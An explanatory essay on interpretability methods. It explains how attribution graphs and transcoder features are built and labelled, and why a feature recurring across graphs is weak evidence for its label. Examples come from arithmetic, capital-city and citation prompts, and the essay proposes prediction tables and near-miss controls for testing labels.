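# Recurring features in attribution graphs as evidence for what the features mean

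## Features, labels and attribution graphs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by its internal computations. It currently focuses mainly on language models, which take in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal components that contributed to a model's output on a single prompt and how strongly each acted on the others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the current form of the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, where both groups worked.

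An automatic training procedure produces the features in an attribution graph without naming them. A person or another language model then gives each feature a short label, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Researchers tend to trust a label more when its feature plays the same role in many graphs. Whether this repetition justifies that trust depends on how the graphs are made and what the labels are based on.

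### From neurons to features

Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information from one token position to another, while MLP layers use many neurons to process the information at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it.

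Individual neurons are mostly poor units for explaining a model. A typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it becomes active on many unrelated concepts, so no short description fits it. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons that also help represent other concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It takes the vector of activations h at one place in the model and computes a much longer vector

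z = f(W_enc h + b_enc),

where f removes negative values. It then rebuilds the original as W_dec z + b_dec. Training pushes the rebuilt vector towards the original and also pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a feature. The list of features is often 32 times as long as the input vector, or longer, according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, who built the open-source library that many outside groups use for this work. With so many features available and so few active at once, each has a fair chance of standing for one thing.

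An SAE describes which information is present at some point in the model. To study how an MLP layer turns one set of features into another, researchers use a transcoder, which takes the layer's input and predicts its output through sparse features. This lets them follow one feature's effect on another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation, which varies with the prompt, multiplied by a weight that is the same for every prompt. To check that the features were still interpretable, they shuffled 50 random transcoder features together with 50 random SAE features and tried to interpret each without knowing its origin. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

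In the simplest design, each MLP layer has its own transcoder, and a feature writes only to that layer's output. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at any layer is therefore the sum of contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones. This shortens the chains of features a reader has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed these into features in the first layer. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

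The per-layer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another. The simpler CLT graph did not show this reinforcement. If it also occurs in the original model, the CLT graph is less faithful to that model than the per-layer graph.

Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with transcoder features gives a replacement model, a rough but readable approximation of the original. For a small 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for half of their test prompts. They included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

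### Building the Dallas graph

In the standard teaching example, Haiku has to name a state capital without being told the state. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continues with "Austin". The output doesn't show whether Haiku got the answer in two steps (Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin) or from a memorised association between the words.

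To build the graph, researchers run the model on the prompt and record which features are active on each token. For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used a CLT with 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token. Each node is a feature at one token position, so a feature active on both "Dallas" and "is" appears as two nodes.

Since the replacement model alone often gets the answer wrong, the method corrects it for this one prompt. At each layer and position, it adds an error node equal to the real MLP layer's output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. It also fixes how much each position attends to each other position, and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps, at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and output on this prompt.

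Error nodes have no inputs and no interpretation, so the explanation stops wherever one of them matters. Because attention is frozen, the graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last token, but not why the model moved it there.

With those parts fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear, and the edges become simple to compute. The edge from a source s to a target t is

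A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the summed strength of all the linear routes between the two, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature. The edge is 6. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 3 and an error node contributes −1, the total input to "say Austin" is 8, and the feature is active if that exceeds its threshold.

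Most features matter to the output through intermediaries, so direct edges alone understate them. Node influence counts every path. One takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1; in the invented example "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "say Austin". If A now stands for the table of these shares, the sum

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

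adds up the strength of paths of every length, where the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If "say Austin" supplies half the input to the output "Austin" and "Texas" supplies a further fifth directly, the influence of "Texas" is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. (When the graph covers several candidate outputs, one averages over them by their probability.) Absolute values throw away the sign, so a feature that pushes against the answer can score as high as one that pushes for it. Influence ranks features by how much they matter, and one has to go back to the signed edges for the direction. On a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that it predicted the effect of removing a feature better than either the feature's direct edge to the output or its activation did.

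A raw graph can have millions of edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces inputs only for the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. Pruning then keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes. The choice of threshold is subjective, and it partly determines whether a given feature appears in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues got 236 nodes at a threshold of 0.95, 55 at 0.8 and 27 at 0.7.

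Several features often do nearly the same job on a prompt, so in the last step the researcher manually groups them into a supernode and treats them as one. Hanna and colleagues rebuilt the Dallas graph in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their "Texas" supernode has six features, from layer 4 to layer 20, all on the token "Dallas", and their "capital" supernode has five, all on the word "capital".

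The finished diagram for Haiku has one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". It also has a shortcut from "Dallas" that skips "Texas", so the two-step route coexists with a direct association.

Lindsey and colleagues then went back to the original model and inhibited each group in turn, having fixed the labels and groupings beforehand. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features, left "say a capital" largely alone and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" produced completions that were not capitals at all. (They also swapped the Texas features for those of another state, which changed the answer to match.)

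This is about the best evidence a single prompt can provide, but it applies narrowly. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs only "locally valid". The frozen attention and the error terms are specific to one prompt, so a new prompt needs a new graph. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. A feature that looks dependable across published graphs has therefore been observed in a sample that favours clear explanations.

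### Where labels come from

Labels most often come from text. Researchers run the model over a large corpus, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and look for what those passages share. Labels can also come from the output tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses, which can be read off the weights. These two sources are often enough for features in the early layers, many of which are active on particular words, and in the late layers, where many promote particular words. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so Ameisen and colleagues also looked at each feature's neighbours in the graph, including both its inputs and the nodes it influences.

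Fully annotating one graph takes a researcher one to two hours, so several groups use language models for this instead. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses GPT-5 mini to write a label, such as "Texas", for each feature, based on five passages, the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses, and the prompt under study. A second stage sorts the labelled features into supernodes.

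A feature's label can describe what the feature responds to or what it causes, and the wording often doesn't make clear which. The label "capital", for a feature that is active on the word "capital", describes what the feature responds to. One can check it by giving the model new text and seeing where the feature is active. The label "say a capital" describes what the feature causes. It means that a higher activation makes the names of capital cities more likely as the next token. Checking that requires changing the activation and measuring the output. One feature can fit both descriptions, but evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. In the Gemma graph, Hanna and colleagues named one supernode "capital cities / say a capital city", which combines the two kinds of description.

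"Say X" labels often rest on the wrong kind of evidence. Patel and colleagues tell their annotator to treat "say X" as the stronger claim and to use it sparingly, but the main sign they tell it to look for is that the feature is active on small structural words and that X regularly follows. This shows where the feature is active, not whether it causes the model to produce X. A feature could be active before the name of every capital city in the corpus because such sentences have a recognisable structure, while other features produce the name. The list of promoted tokens is better evidence because it describes an effect, but it covers only the feature's direct effect on the output and is less informative for features in earlier layers.

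Even a careful label describes its feature only approximately. Lindsey and colleagues call the brief labels on their graphs "very rough interpretations". Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but found none. Each candidate was active on only some of the prompts, so each must represent something narrower than its label.

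### Fifty graphs and one label

Suppose a feature labelled "say a capital" appears in the attribution graphs of fifty prompts. In each graph, the "capital" features feed into it, and it feeds into the features for the right city. How much better supported is the label after fifty graphs than after one?

A feature's label is a general claim, and one prompt tests it on only one case. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. Only other inputs can show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, and whether the Polish feature is ever active when the later one is not. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from five organisations, makes the same point about whole graphs, which it calls "execution traces". A graph can show how a model added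 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds in general. The review notes that general findings have often come from studying many related prompts together. But Hanna and colleagues write that how to combine the circuits of several inputs into one account of a task "is still unknown".

Some apparent repetition is also weak evidence for what a feature means. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on 100 capital-city questions, half of which went through a US state and half through a country, and it found a supernode for the intermediate place in 97. This is good evidence that the model regularly takes the intermediate step, but little evidence about any one feature, because the place changes from question to question and the features change with it. Features can also appear in a graph without contributing much to the answer. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows a graph of the Dallas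 question for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, in which many weak supernodes labelled for other states and their capitals hardly affect the output. Here, a feature counts as recurring only if it appears across graphs with the same inputs, targets and signs, and has real influence on the answer.

Even then, the fifty cases may not amount to fifty tests of the label. On the final "is" of the Gemma prompt, Hanna and colleagues found both the group for saying a capital city and another group that they labelled "preposition followed by place name". Every prompt of the form "the capital of the state containing X is" calls for a capital city, which is also a place name, so fifty such prompts would not reveal whether the two labels had been swapped by mistake. A group's appearance in a graph supports one label over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that label.

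A feature could play the same role in many attribution graphs and still have the wrong label. In their graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues put one feature in the supernode for Michael Jordan and other celebrities because it is active on his name and contributes to "basketball". The feature is more strongly active on the word "synergy". It might well play the same role in fifty prompts about Jordan, but none of them would contain "synergy", so they would not show that the label is wrong.

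Graphs can also be dependent for reasons unrelated to the choice of prompts. The connection between two features depends partly on a virtual weight that is the same on every prompt, so some of the agreement between graphs is automatic. And if an annotator used a feature's neighbours to write its label, finding those neighbours again in another graph repeats evidence already used for the label.

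## Writing down what a label predicts, with addition as the example

When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, they found a feature that tends to be active just before a number ending in 5. From the passages where it was active, they took it for a "sum ends in 5" feature. They later realised that it is active when the model has to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Those sums end in 5, so the text that followed was consistent with the wrong label.

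Seeing the feature recur would not have corrected the mistake. Graphs for 36+59, 16+29 and 46+79 would all contain it, on the same token and with the same effect on the answer. All three answers also end in 5, so someone who started with the wrong label would have become more confident in it.

To catch the mistake, one has to write down what each label predicts and find a prompt on which the predictions differ. One such prompt is 27+48, because the answer, 75, ends in 5, but the last digits being added are 7 and 8. The label "sum ends in 5" predicts that the feature is active on this prompt, while "6 and 9" predicts that it is inactive.

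### Every sum from 0+0 to 99+99

Most labels cover more inputs than anyone can list, but small sums can be listed in full. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and recorded how active each feature was on the "=" token. They show each feature's activity in an operand plot (the operands are the two numbers being added), a 100-by-100 grid with one cell per prompt, shaded by the feature's activation. The plot shows every prompt in this set that activates the feature, so nobody has to guess the pattern from a few passages.

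A feature that depends only on the sum produces diagonal stripes, because a+b is constant along a diagonal. One that depends on the last digits of a and b produces a regular grid. A "sum ends in 5" feature would have a stripe every ten cells, for 1,000 active cells. A feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, in either order, would have 200 active cells, all on those stripes. The two labels therefore differ on 800 of the 10,000 prompts.

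Twenty sums drawn at random have about an 81% chance of including at least one of those 800. If "6 and 9" is the right label, twenty sums chosen because the feature appears in their graphs would include hardly any of them, since an attribution graph normally shows only active features. Choosing graphs this way excludes the prompts that could have revealed the mistake.

The plot also guards against the opposite error, a label that is too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues had trouble telling whether a feature responded only to a limited set of inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in the text they had looked at. Each addition problem appears once on the grid, so problems that are common in text don't outnumber rare ones.

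The idea came from work on neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) made plots of this kind for four open models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, and found that many of the neurons important for arithmetic follow simple rules, which they call heuristics. For example, one neuron is highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of numbers in that range. To match neurons with rules, they listed the prompts on which a neuron following a given rule should be active and compared this list with the prompts that activated the neuron most. They accepted the rule if the overlap exceeded 0.6. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation.

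Writing the list first is the right procedure, but there are two ways to measure overlap. The label "sum ends in 5" covers 100% of the prompts on which the 6-and-9 feature is active, but the feature is active on only 20% of the prompts the label covers. Passages collected because the feature was active can give only the first figure, which is why the wrong label seemed to fit so well.

### How Haiku gets from 36+59 to 95

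In the graph for "calc: 36+59=", largely separate groups of features produce the last digit and the rough size of the answer. For the last digit, features for a number ending in 9 feed features for adding such a number. These feed features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which feed features for a sum ending in 5. For the rough size, features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The two groups together produce the answer, 95.

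Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle lookup-table features. Each is like one entry in a table of sums. It is active for a particular combination of inputs and passes on a property of the result. The graph contains both a 6-and-9 feature and "sum ends in 5" features. All of them are active on the "=" token of this prompt and push towards an answer ending in 5, so the two kinds are easy to confuse.

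Haiku needs the lookup features because a single feature can't detect a sum in one step. Attention copies information about each number to the "=" token, where the contributions add up. Before the threshold, the input to a feature that reads them directly is

h(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c,

where p(a) is whatever the first number contributes, q(b) is whatever the second contributes, and c is a constant. Now take two sums, a+b and a′+b′, and exchange their second numbers. Since both sides contain the same terms,

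h(a, b) + h(a′, b′) = h(a, b′) + h(a′, b).

If the feature is active on both original sums, each term on the left exceeds the threshold. The two sides are equal, so at least one term on the right must exceed it too. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1+4 and 2+3, so it would also have to be active on 1+3 or 2+4, which make 4 and 6.

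The problem is worse for last digits than that example suggests. Of the hundred pairs of single digits, ten have a sum ending in 5 and ninety don't. Swapping the second digits of any two of the ten produces two of the ninety. There are 45 such swaps, and together they produce each of the ninety exactly once. A one-step detector that is active on all ten pairs must also be active on at least one of the two pairs from each swap. It would therefore be active on at least 45 of the ninety, which makes it useless as a detector of sums ending in 5.

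The constraint says something about labels that no number of appearances could. If each of a feature's inputs depends on only one of the two numbers, "sum ends in 5" cannot be an accurate label for it, however many graphs seem to agree. A genuine "sum ends in 5" feature needs inputs that have already combined the numbers, and this is what Ameisen and colleagues found when they looked at the connections between features across the whole grid. The features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from 6+9 features, 7+8 features and others of the kind. (The constraint also suggests a check on the corrected label. A feature that read the digits directly and was active on both 6+9 and 9+6 would have to be active on 6+6 or 9+9 as well, so those sums are worth trying.)

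Ameisen and colleagues then tested the graph by setting each group of features to the negative of its original activation. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the 6-and-9 features and the later features leading to the last digit, while the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. When they instead inhibited the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6+6 would suggest, and they warn against reading much into the particular digits. Inhibiting the features for the approximate size of the two numbers disturbed the rough size of the answer but not its last digit.

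Inhibiting the 6-and-9 features themselves spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. Inhibiting the feature for a sum ending in 95 spread them over a wider range.

These results are good evidence that the model computes the last digit and the rough size by separate routes, but they don't favor "6 and 9" over "sum ends in 5" as the feature's label. Inhibiting a feature with either meaning should disrupt the last digit of 36+59. Repeating the experiment on 27+48 would distinguish the two labels. If the feature means "sum ends in 5", removing it should disrupt the last digit there too, but if it means "6 and 9", removing it should have no effect because it would already be inactive.

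### What one more prompt is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a feature is active on 95% of the prompts where its correct label predicts activity and on 5% of the prompts where that label predicts silence. We run twenty prompts that each add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and the feature is active on all of them. The probability of this result is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, whether the correct label is "6 and 9" or "sum ends in 5". The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the twenty prompts don't favor either label.

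The probability that the feature is silent on 27+48 is 0.95 if "6 and 9" is correct and 0.05 if "sum ends in 5" is correct. If the feature is silent, this one prompt therefore favours "6 and 9" by 19 to 1.

This ratio multiplies the annotator's starting odds. An annotator who had thought "sum ends in 5" four times as likely as "6 and 9" would now favour "6 and 9" by 19 to 4, a probability of about 83%. If the feature had been active on 27+48, the evidence would have favoured "sum ends in 5" just as strongly.

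The twenty appearances don't help in choosing between these two labels, but they can help rule out others. For example, the feature might mean "about 36 plus about 60", a label that some other features in the same graph have. If so, it should be inactive on 16+79. If it is active there, that appearance is 19 to 1 evidence against the label, and a few more like it would be enough to reject it. Varied prompts help because they can rule out more rival labels, and one can only tell whether the prompts varied in the right way by naming those rivals.

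The figure of 19 to 1 depends heavily on the assumption that a feature rarely misses a case its label covers, but actual features miss many. None of the candidate features for "during" was active on all twelve prompts that Ameisen and colleagues tried. They also describe how a narrow feature can take over some of a broader feature's cases, so that the broader one covers something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". If a correctly labelled feature missed 40% of the cases it should cover, the probability of it being inactive on 27+48 would be 0.4 under "sum ends in 5", and the evidence for "6 and 9" would fall to a little over 2 to 1.

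More prompts can make up for this if they use different pairs of final digits. A "sum ends in 5" feature that had lost its 7+8 cases to another feature would be inactive on 27+48, 37+58 and every other sum with final digits 7 and 8, so ten such prompts would provide little more evidence than one. Sums such as 31+44 and 22+53 would be better.

### The same feature in tables and citations

The 6-and-9 feature is also the best published argument for trusting recurrence. The Anthropic researchers who applied the method to Haiku first asked for the sum of 36 and 59 in a full sentence. The graph had the same input, lookup and sum features as the graph for the bare "calc:" prompt, so the features don't depend on that format. The researchers then searched ordinary text for places where the 6-and-9 feature was active, and found it in passages that contain no addition problem.

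One passage is a garbled table of astronomical measurements. The feature is active where the model must predict the minute when an observation period ends. The period began at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the expected minute is 45. Another passage is a table of business costs in which each row adds roughly the same amount to the one before. A third is a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature is active before the year of publication, 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives 1995.

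These contexts rule out some rival labels that a list of bare sums could not. The feature can't be a detector for plus signs or other arithmetic notation, because these contexts contain none. It also isn't simply responding to the digits 6 and 9 in the text. The citation doesn't contain 59, so the model has to supply it from what it has learned about the journal. In the astronomical table, the model has to infer the length of the period from the pattern of earlier rows. This supports "adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9" as a description of something more abstract than the text.

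The cost table is weaker evidence. The last two costs are $26,880 and $35,820, a difference of $8,940. To find a 6 plus a 9 here, one has to ignore the last three digits of the old cost and round the increase to nine thousand. The model may do exactly that, but a reader who already knows the feature is active in a passage full of numbers can usually find some way to get a 6 and a 9 from it.

For the citation, the researchers also computed an attribution graph. In it they found five features that they recognised from the graphs of simple sums, now combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0. Suppressing the 6-and-9 features had a weak direct effect on the output, but the indirect effect through the later sum features was strong enough to change the model's prediction. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 features with features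 for adding 9 to 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the lookup features determine the last digit.

This is much better evidence than another appearance would have been, because the experimenters had a definite digit to look for, in text very unlike the sums where they first found the features. The result shows that the lookup features have the same function in a citation as in "calc: 36+59=".

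But none of this evidence helps to choose between the two original labels. The expected number ends in 5 in all three passages (in the cost table, its thousands do), so a feature for sums ending in 5 would have been active in all of them. The swap experiment doesn't separate the labels either, because replacing "sum ends in 5" with "sum ends in 8" would also turn 1995 into 1998. A citation from volume 37 of a journal founded in 1959 would separate them. It would also date from 1995, but the final digits added would be 7 and 8, so a 6-and-9 feature should be inactive and a feature for sums ending in 5 should be active. The operand plot already answers the question for bare sums, but someone would have to run this test to answer it for citations.

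The effect of a lookup feature can also change with context. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27. Features for 4+5 are active, and by default they push the model towards saying 9, which would be wrong here. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour using the 9 as an intermediate result for the multiplication. "Say a number ending in 9" would be a poor label for the 4+5 features even though they do promote that output, because on this prompt they also contribute to 27. Graphs of simple sums could not have shown this, because the sum is always the answer in those prompts.

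### When the rival is a different account of the calculation

A rival label can also describe a different computation, rather than a narrower or broader version of the first. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found 28 neurons in layer 18 that contribute to ordinary addition, and subsets of these neurons are also important for questions about months, weekdays and hours. (These are neurons of the original model, not transcoder features, but the problem of labelling them is the same.) Their recurrence across these tasks doesn't show what they compute. They might compute the answer's position in the year, which here is 2, for February. Or they might compute the plain sum, 6+8=14, which later layers then convert to February.

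Both accounts fit a single question, but they make different predictions when two questions have the same month as their answer and different sums, such as 3 and 15, which both correspond to March. If layer 18 held only the month, these two sums should be interchangeable. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the model's activations that carries the result at this stage and copied it from months questions into ordinary sums. The model never output a month. In over 60% of cases it output the plain sum or the plain sum plus 100, and it gave different numbers for questions with the same month but different sums.

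Llama's activations can contain the correct sum even when its answer is wrong. It gets many questions with large offsets wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. In 63% of the interventions that used activations from incorrectly answered questions, copying them into an addition problem still produced the right total, which is 30 for the October example. Someone looking only at the final answers would have counted these cases as failures of addition.

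The label for the whole group also predicts what removal should do. Setting all 28 neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping those 28 and zeroing every other neuron in the layer left it at 86%. Some labels for individual neurons have equally definite consequences. Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and removing just these two shifted probability from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, which is what one would expect from losing that one piece of information. (Neurons in Llama multiply two readings of their input, so the parallelogram constraint doesn't bind them as it binds a transcoder feature.)

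An operand plot can't replace such tests. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for the counterparts of the 28 neurons among the features of three open-source transcoders. They found features whose weights closely match single neurons and whose operand plots resemble those of the neurons. Of the features that write to the part of the activations carrying the sum, only these had strong causal effects, and removing their contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. They also found a weaker population of features that match the neurons less closely, which they regard as an artefact of transcoder training.

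The removal experiment was needed to establish that the matching features affect the answer, because an operand plot shows only when a feature is active. The plot can support the label "active on sums of this kind", but not "contributes this property of the sum to the answer".

### A label that can fail

A short label leaves most of this unstated. "Sum ends in 5" could describe either what the feature responds to or what effect it has. The 6-and-9 feature directly promotes numbers ending in 5, so the original label was roughly right about its effect. But it implied the wrong thing about when the feature is active.

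One can make a label testable by expanding it into five statements about when the feature is active, what feeds it, what it promotes, when it should be silent, and what removing it should do. It helps to do the same for the most plausible rival label. The statements for the two labels here would look like this.

| | "6 and 9" | "Sum ends in 5" |
|---|---|---|
| Active when | The model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, in any kind of text | The model adds any two numbers whose sum ends in 5, in any kind of text |
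| What feeds it | Features for adding a number ending in 6 or a number ending in 9 | Lookup features for 6+9, 7+8, 1+4 and so on |
| What it promotes | Features for a sum ending in 5, and numbers ending in 5 if the sum is the final answer | More exact sum features, such as one for 95, and numbers ending in 5 if the sum is the final answer |
| Silent on | 27+48, 31+44, 36+58 | 36+58 |
| Effect of removing it | Disturbs the last digit of 36+59 and leaves 27+48 alone | Disturbs the last digit of both |

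The line on promotion barely distinguishes the two labels, so evidence about outputs will do little to help choose between them. The lines on activity and silence distinguish them immediately, and checking these takes only one forward pass per prompt (running the model once, with no intervention). Checking the line on inputs requires a graph, and checking the line on removal requires an intervention. The removal check matters most when the claim is that the feature contributes to the answer, since a feature can be active and silent on the predicted prompts without contributing.

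Each line also needs a cut-off, fixed before anyone sees the results. A feature that reaches 3% of its maximum activation on 27+48 is inactive for most purposes, but someone who favors the label "sum ends in 5" could count it as active. A prediction about removing a feature must specify which outputs should change and by how much. Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for a heuristic, then measured accuracy on 100 prompts that the heuristic covers and 100 that it doesn't, all of which the model had answered correctly before the removal. Accuracy should fall further on the prompts the heuristic covers. If it falls equally on both sets, the neurons may matter to arithmetic, but the label doesn't describe what they contribute.

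Outside arithmetic, the hardest prediction to write down is where the feature should be inactive. There is no grid of 10,000 prompts for "say a capital", and passages in which the feature is active don't supply this prediction. One has to think of a case that a rival label covers and this one doesn't. If the rival is "preposition followed by place name", a prompt such as "the largest city in the state containing Dallas is" would do, because the answer, Houston, is a place but not a capital.

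## Choosing prompts and counting appearances

Testing the label "say a capital" by counting requires two sets of prompts. If the label is correct, the feature should appear in the graph with a certain role on target prompts, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and be inactive on control prompts, such as "the largest city in the state containing Dallas is". The result depends on which prompts go into each set and on what counts as an appearance, so it is best to decide both before looking at any graphs.

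### Varying the target prompts

Changing only the city in one sentence is the easiest way to get twenty target prompts but the least informative, because a feature that responds to the phrase "the capital of the state containing" will be active on all twenty. Rewording the sentence avoids this problem. For example, "People in Tucson elect a state legislature that meets in" calls for a capital without using the word. Replacing American states with countries or Canadian provinces would show whether a feature is really about US geography, and using a quiz, a table or a travel diary would show whether it depends on the style of an encyclopedia.

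Changing the language is a harder test, and not every label should have to pass it. Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, along with their French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. They did the same for unrelated paragraphs, since some features are active on almost any text. Translations shared many features in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. A late feature that promotes the English word "large" can therefore have a correct label and still be inactive on Chinese text. The annotator has to decide in advance whether the label covers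 other languages. Otherwise, whether inactivity on Chinese text counts as a failure will depend on what the annotator hopes to find.

### Near-miss prompts

A good control prompt resembles a target prompt in everything except what the label describes. Unrelated text is a weak control because it doesn't help distinguish between possible labels. For example, a recipe should not activate a feature for capital cities, but it should not activate one for place names or American politics either.

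Lindsey and colleagues used a near-miss pair to study what determines whether Haiku answers a question. Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Features labelled "can't answer" were active for Batkin and inactive or weaker for Jordan. Features labelled "known answer" and "known entity" were active for Jordan.

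Jordan's name is familiar and the model can also recall his sport, so these two prompts can't separate "knows the answer" from "recognises the name". That takes a familiar name paired with a fact the model can't recall, and another of the paper's examples comes close. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named one he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the paper's co-authors, Haiku replied that it couldn't name a paper, and none of the "known answer" features was active. For the features that were active on Karpathy's name, "recognises the name" is the better label.

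A feature can appear in many target prompts and no control prompts and still be mislabeled, if the two sets differ in more than one way. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) compared questions that need several steps of reasoning with questions that need one remembered fact. One feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning questions and in none of the graphs for remembered facts. The text that activates this feature offers a choice between two things, such as "formal or casual" or "fiction from nonfiction", and Palit and colleagues conclude that it responds to the form of comparative questions. The counts alone would have strongly suggested the label "reasoning", because the two sets of questions differed in form as well as in the number of steps. "Is Tucson in Arizona or Nevada?" would have been a better control, because it offers a choice but needs only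 one fact.

A feature can also recur across most of a target set for reasons unrelated to the concept. In the same work, the feature most informative about sentiment was present for 87 of 100 film reviews, but it was about equally active on favourable and unfavourable ones. Palit and colleagues take it to reflect the language of film reviews, but in their graphs for toxic text they describe the same feature as responding to expletives and slurs. The count of 87 doesn't help to choose between these descriptions, but testing the feature on neutral prose about films and on abuse unrelated to films would.

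Control prompts need checking too. "The largest city in the state containing Tucson is" is a poor control for a feature labeled "say a capital", because the answer, Phoenix, is also the capital of Arizona. If the feature is active there, the label may still be right.

### What counts as an appearance

Token positions shift whenever the wording changes, so one has to match features across prompts regardless of their nodes' positions. But when a label includes a claim about position, the definition should describe that position in words, such as "on the last token before the answer". For example, when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for the planned rhyme are active on the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found that changing these features altered the final word only when the change was made at that line break. A "rabbit" feature that is active on the word "rabbit"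 would not be evidence of planning.

Graphs can also have matching supernodes without containing all the same features. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and their simplified diagrams have the same shared supernodes in all three languages. These supernodes contain 27 features. Twenty were active on all three prompts, but ten of those were missing from at least one pruned graph. All the shared supernodes therefore recur when one compares diagrams, but only 20 of the 27 features recur when one compares activations, and 10 when one compares pruned graphs.

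Part of this difference comes from pruning. Anyone comparing graphs should use one pruning threshold throughout, but this doesn't make the graphs fully comparable, because the usual threshold is a share of the total influence. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a feature has 2% of the total influence on each of two prompts, and that pruning keeps the top 80%. On one prompt, three other features have 30%, 30% and 25%. Together they exceed 80%, so pruning removes the feature. On the other prompt, 98 other features have 1% each, so the feature ranks first and stays. It therefore helps to record a feature's influence as well as whether it survived.

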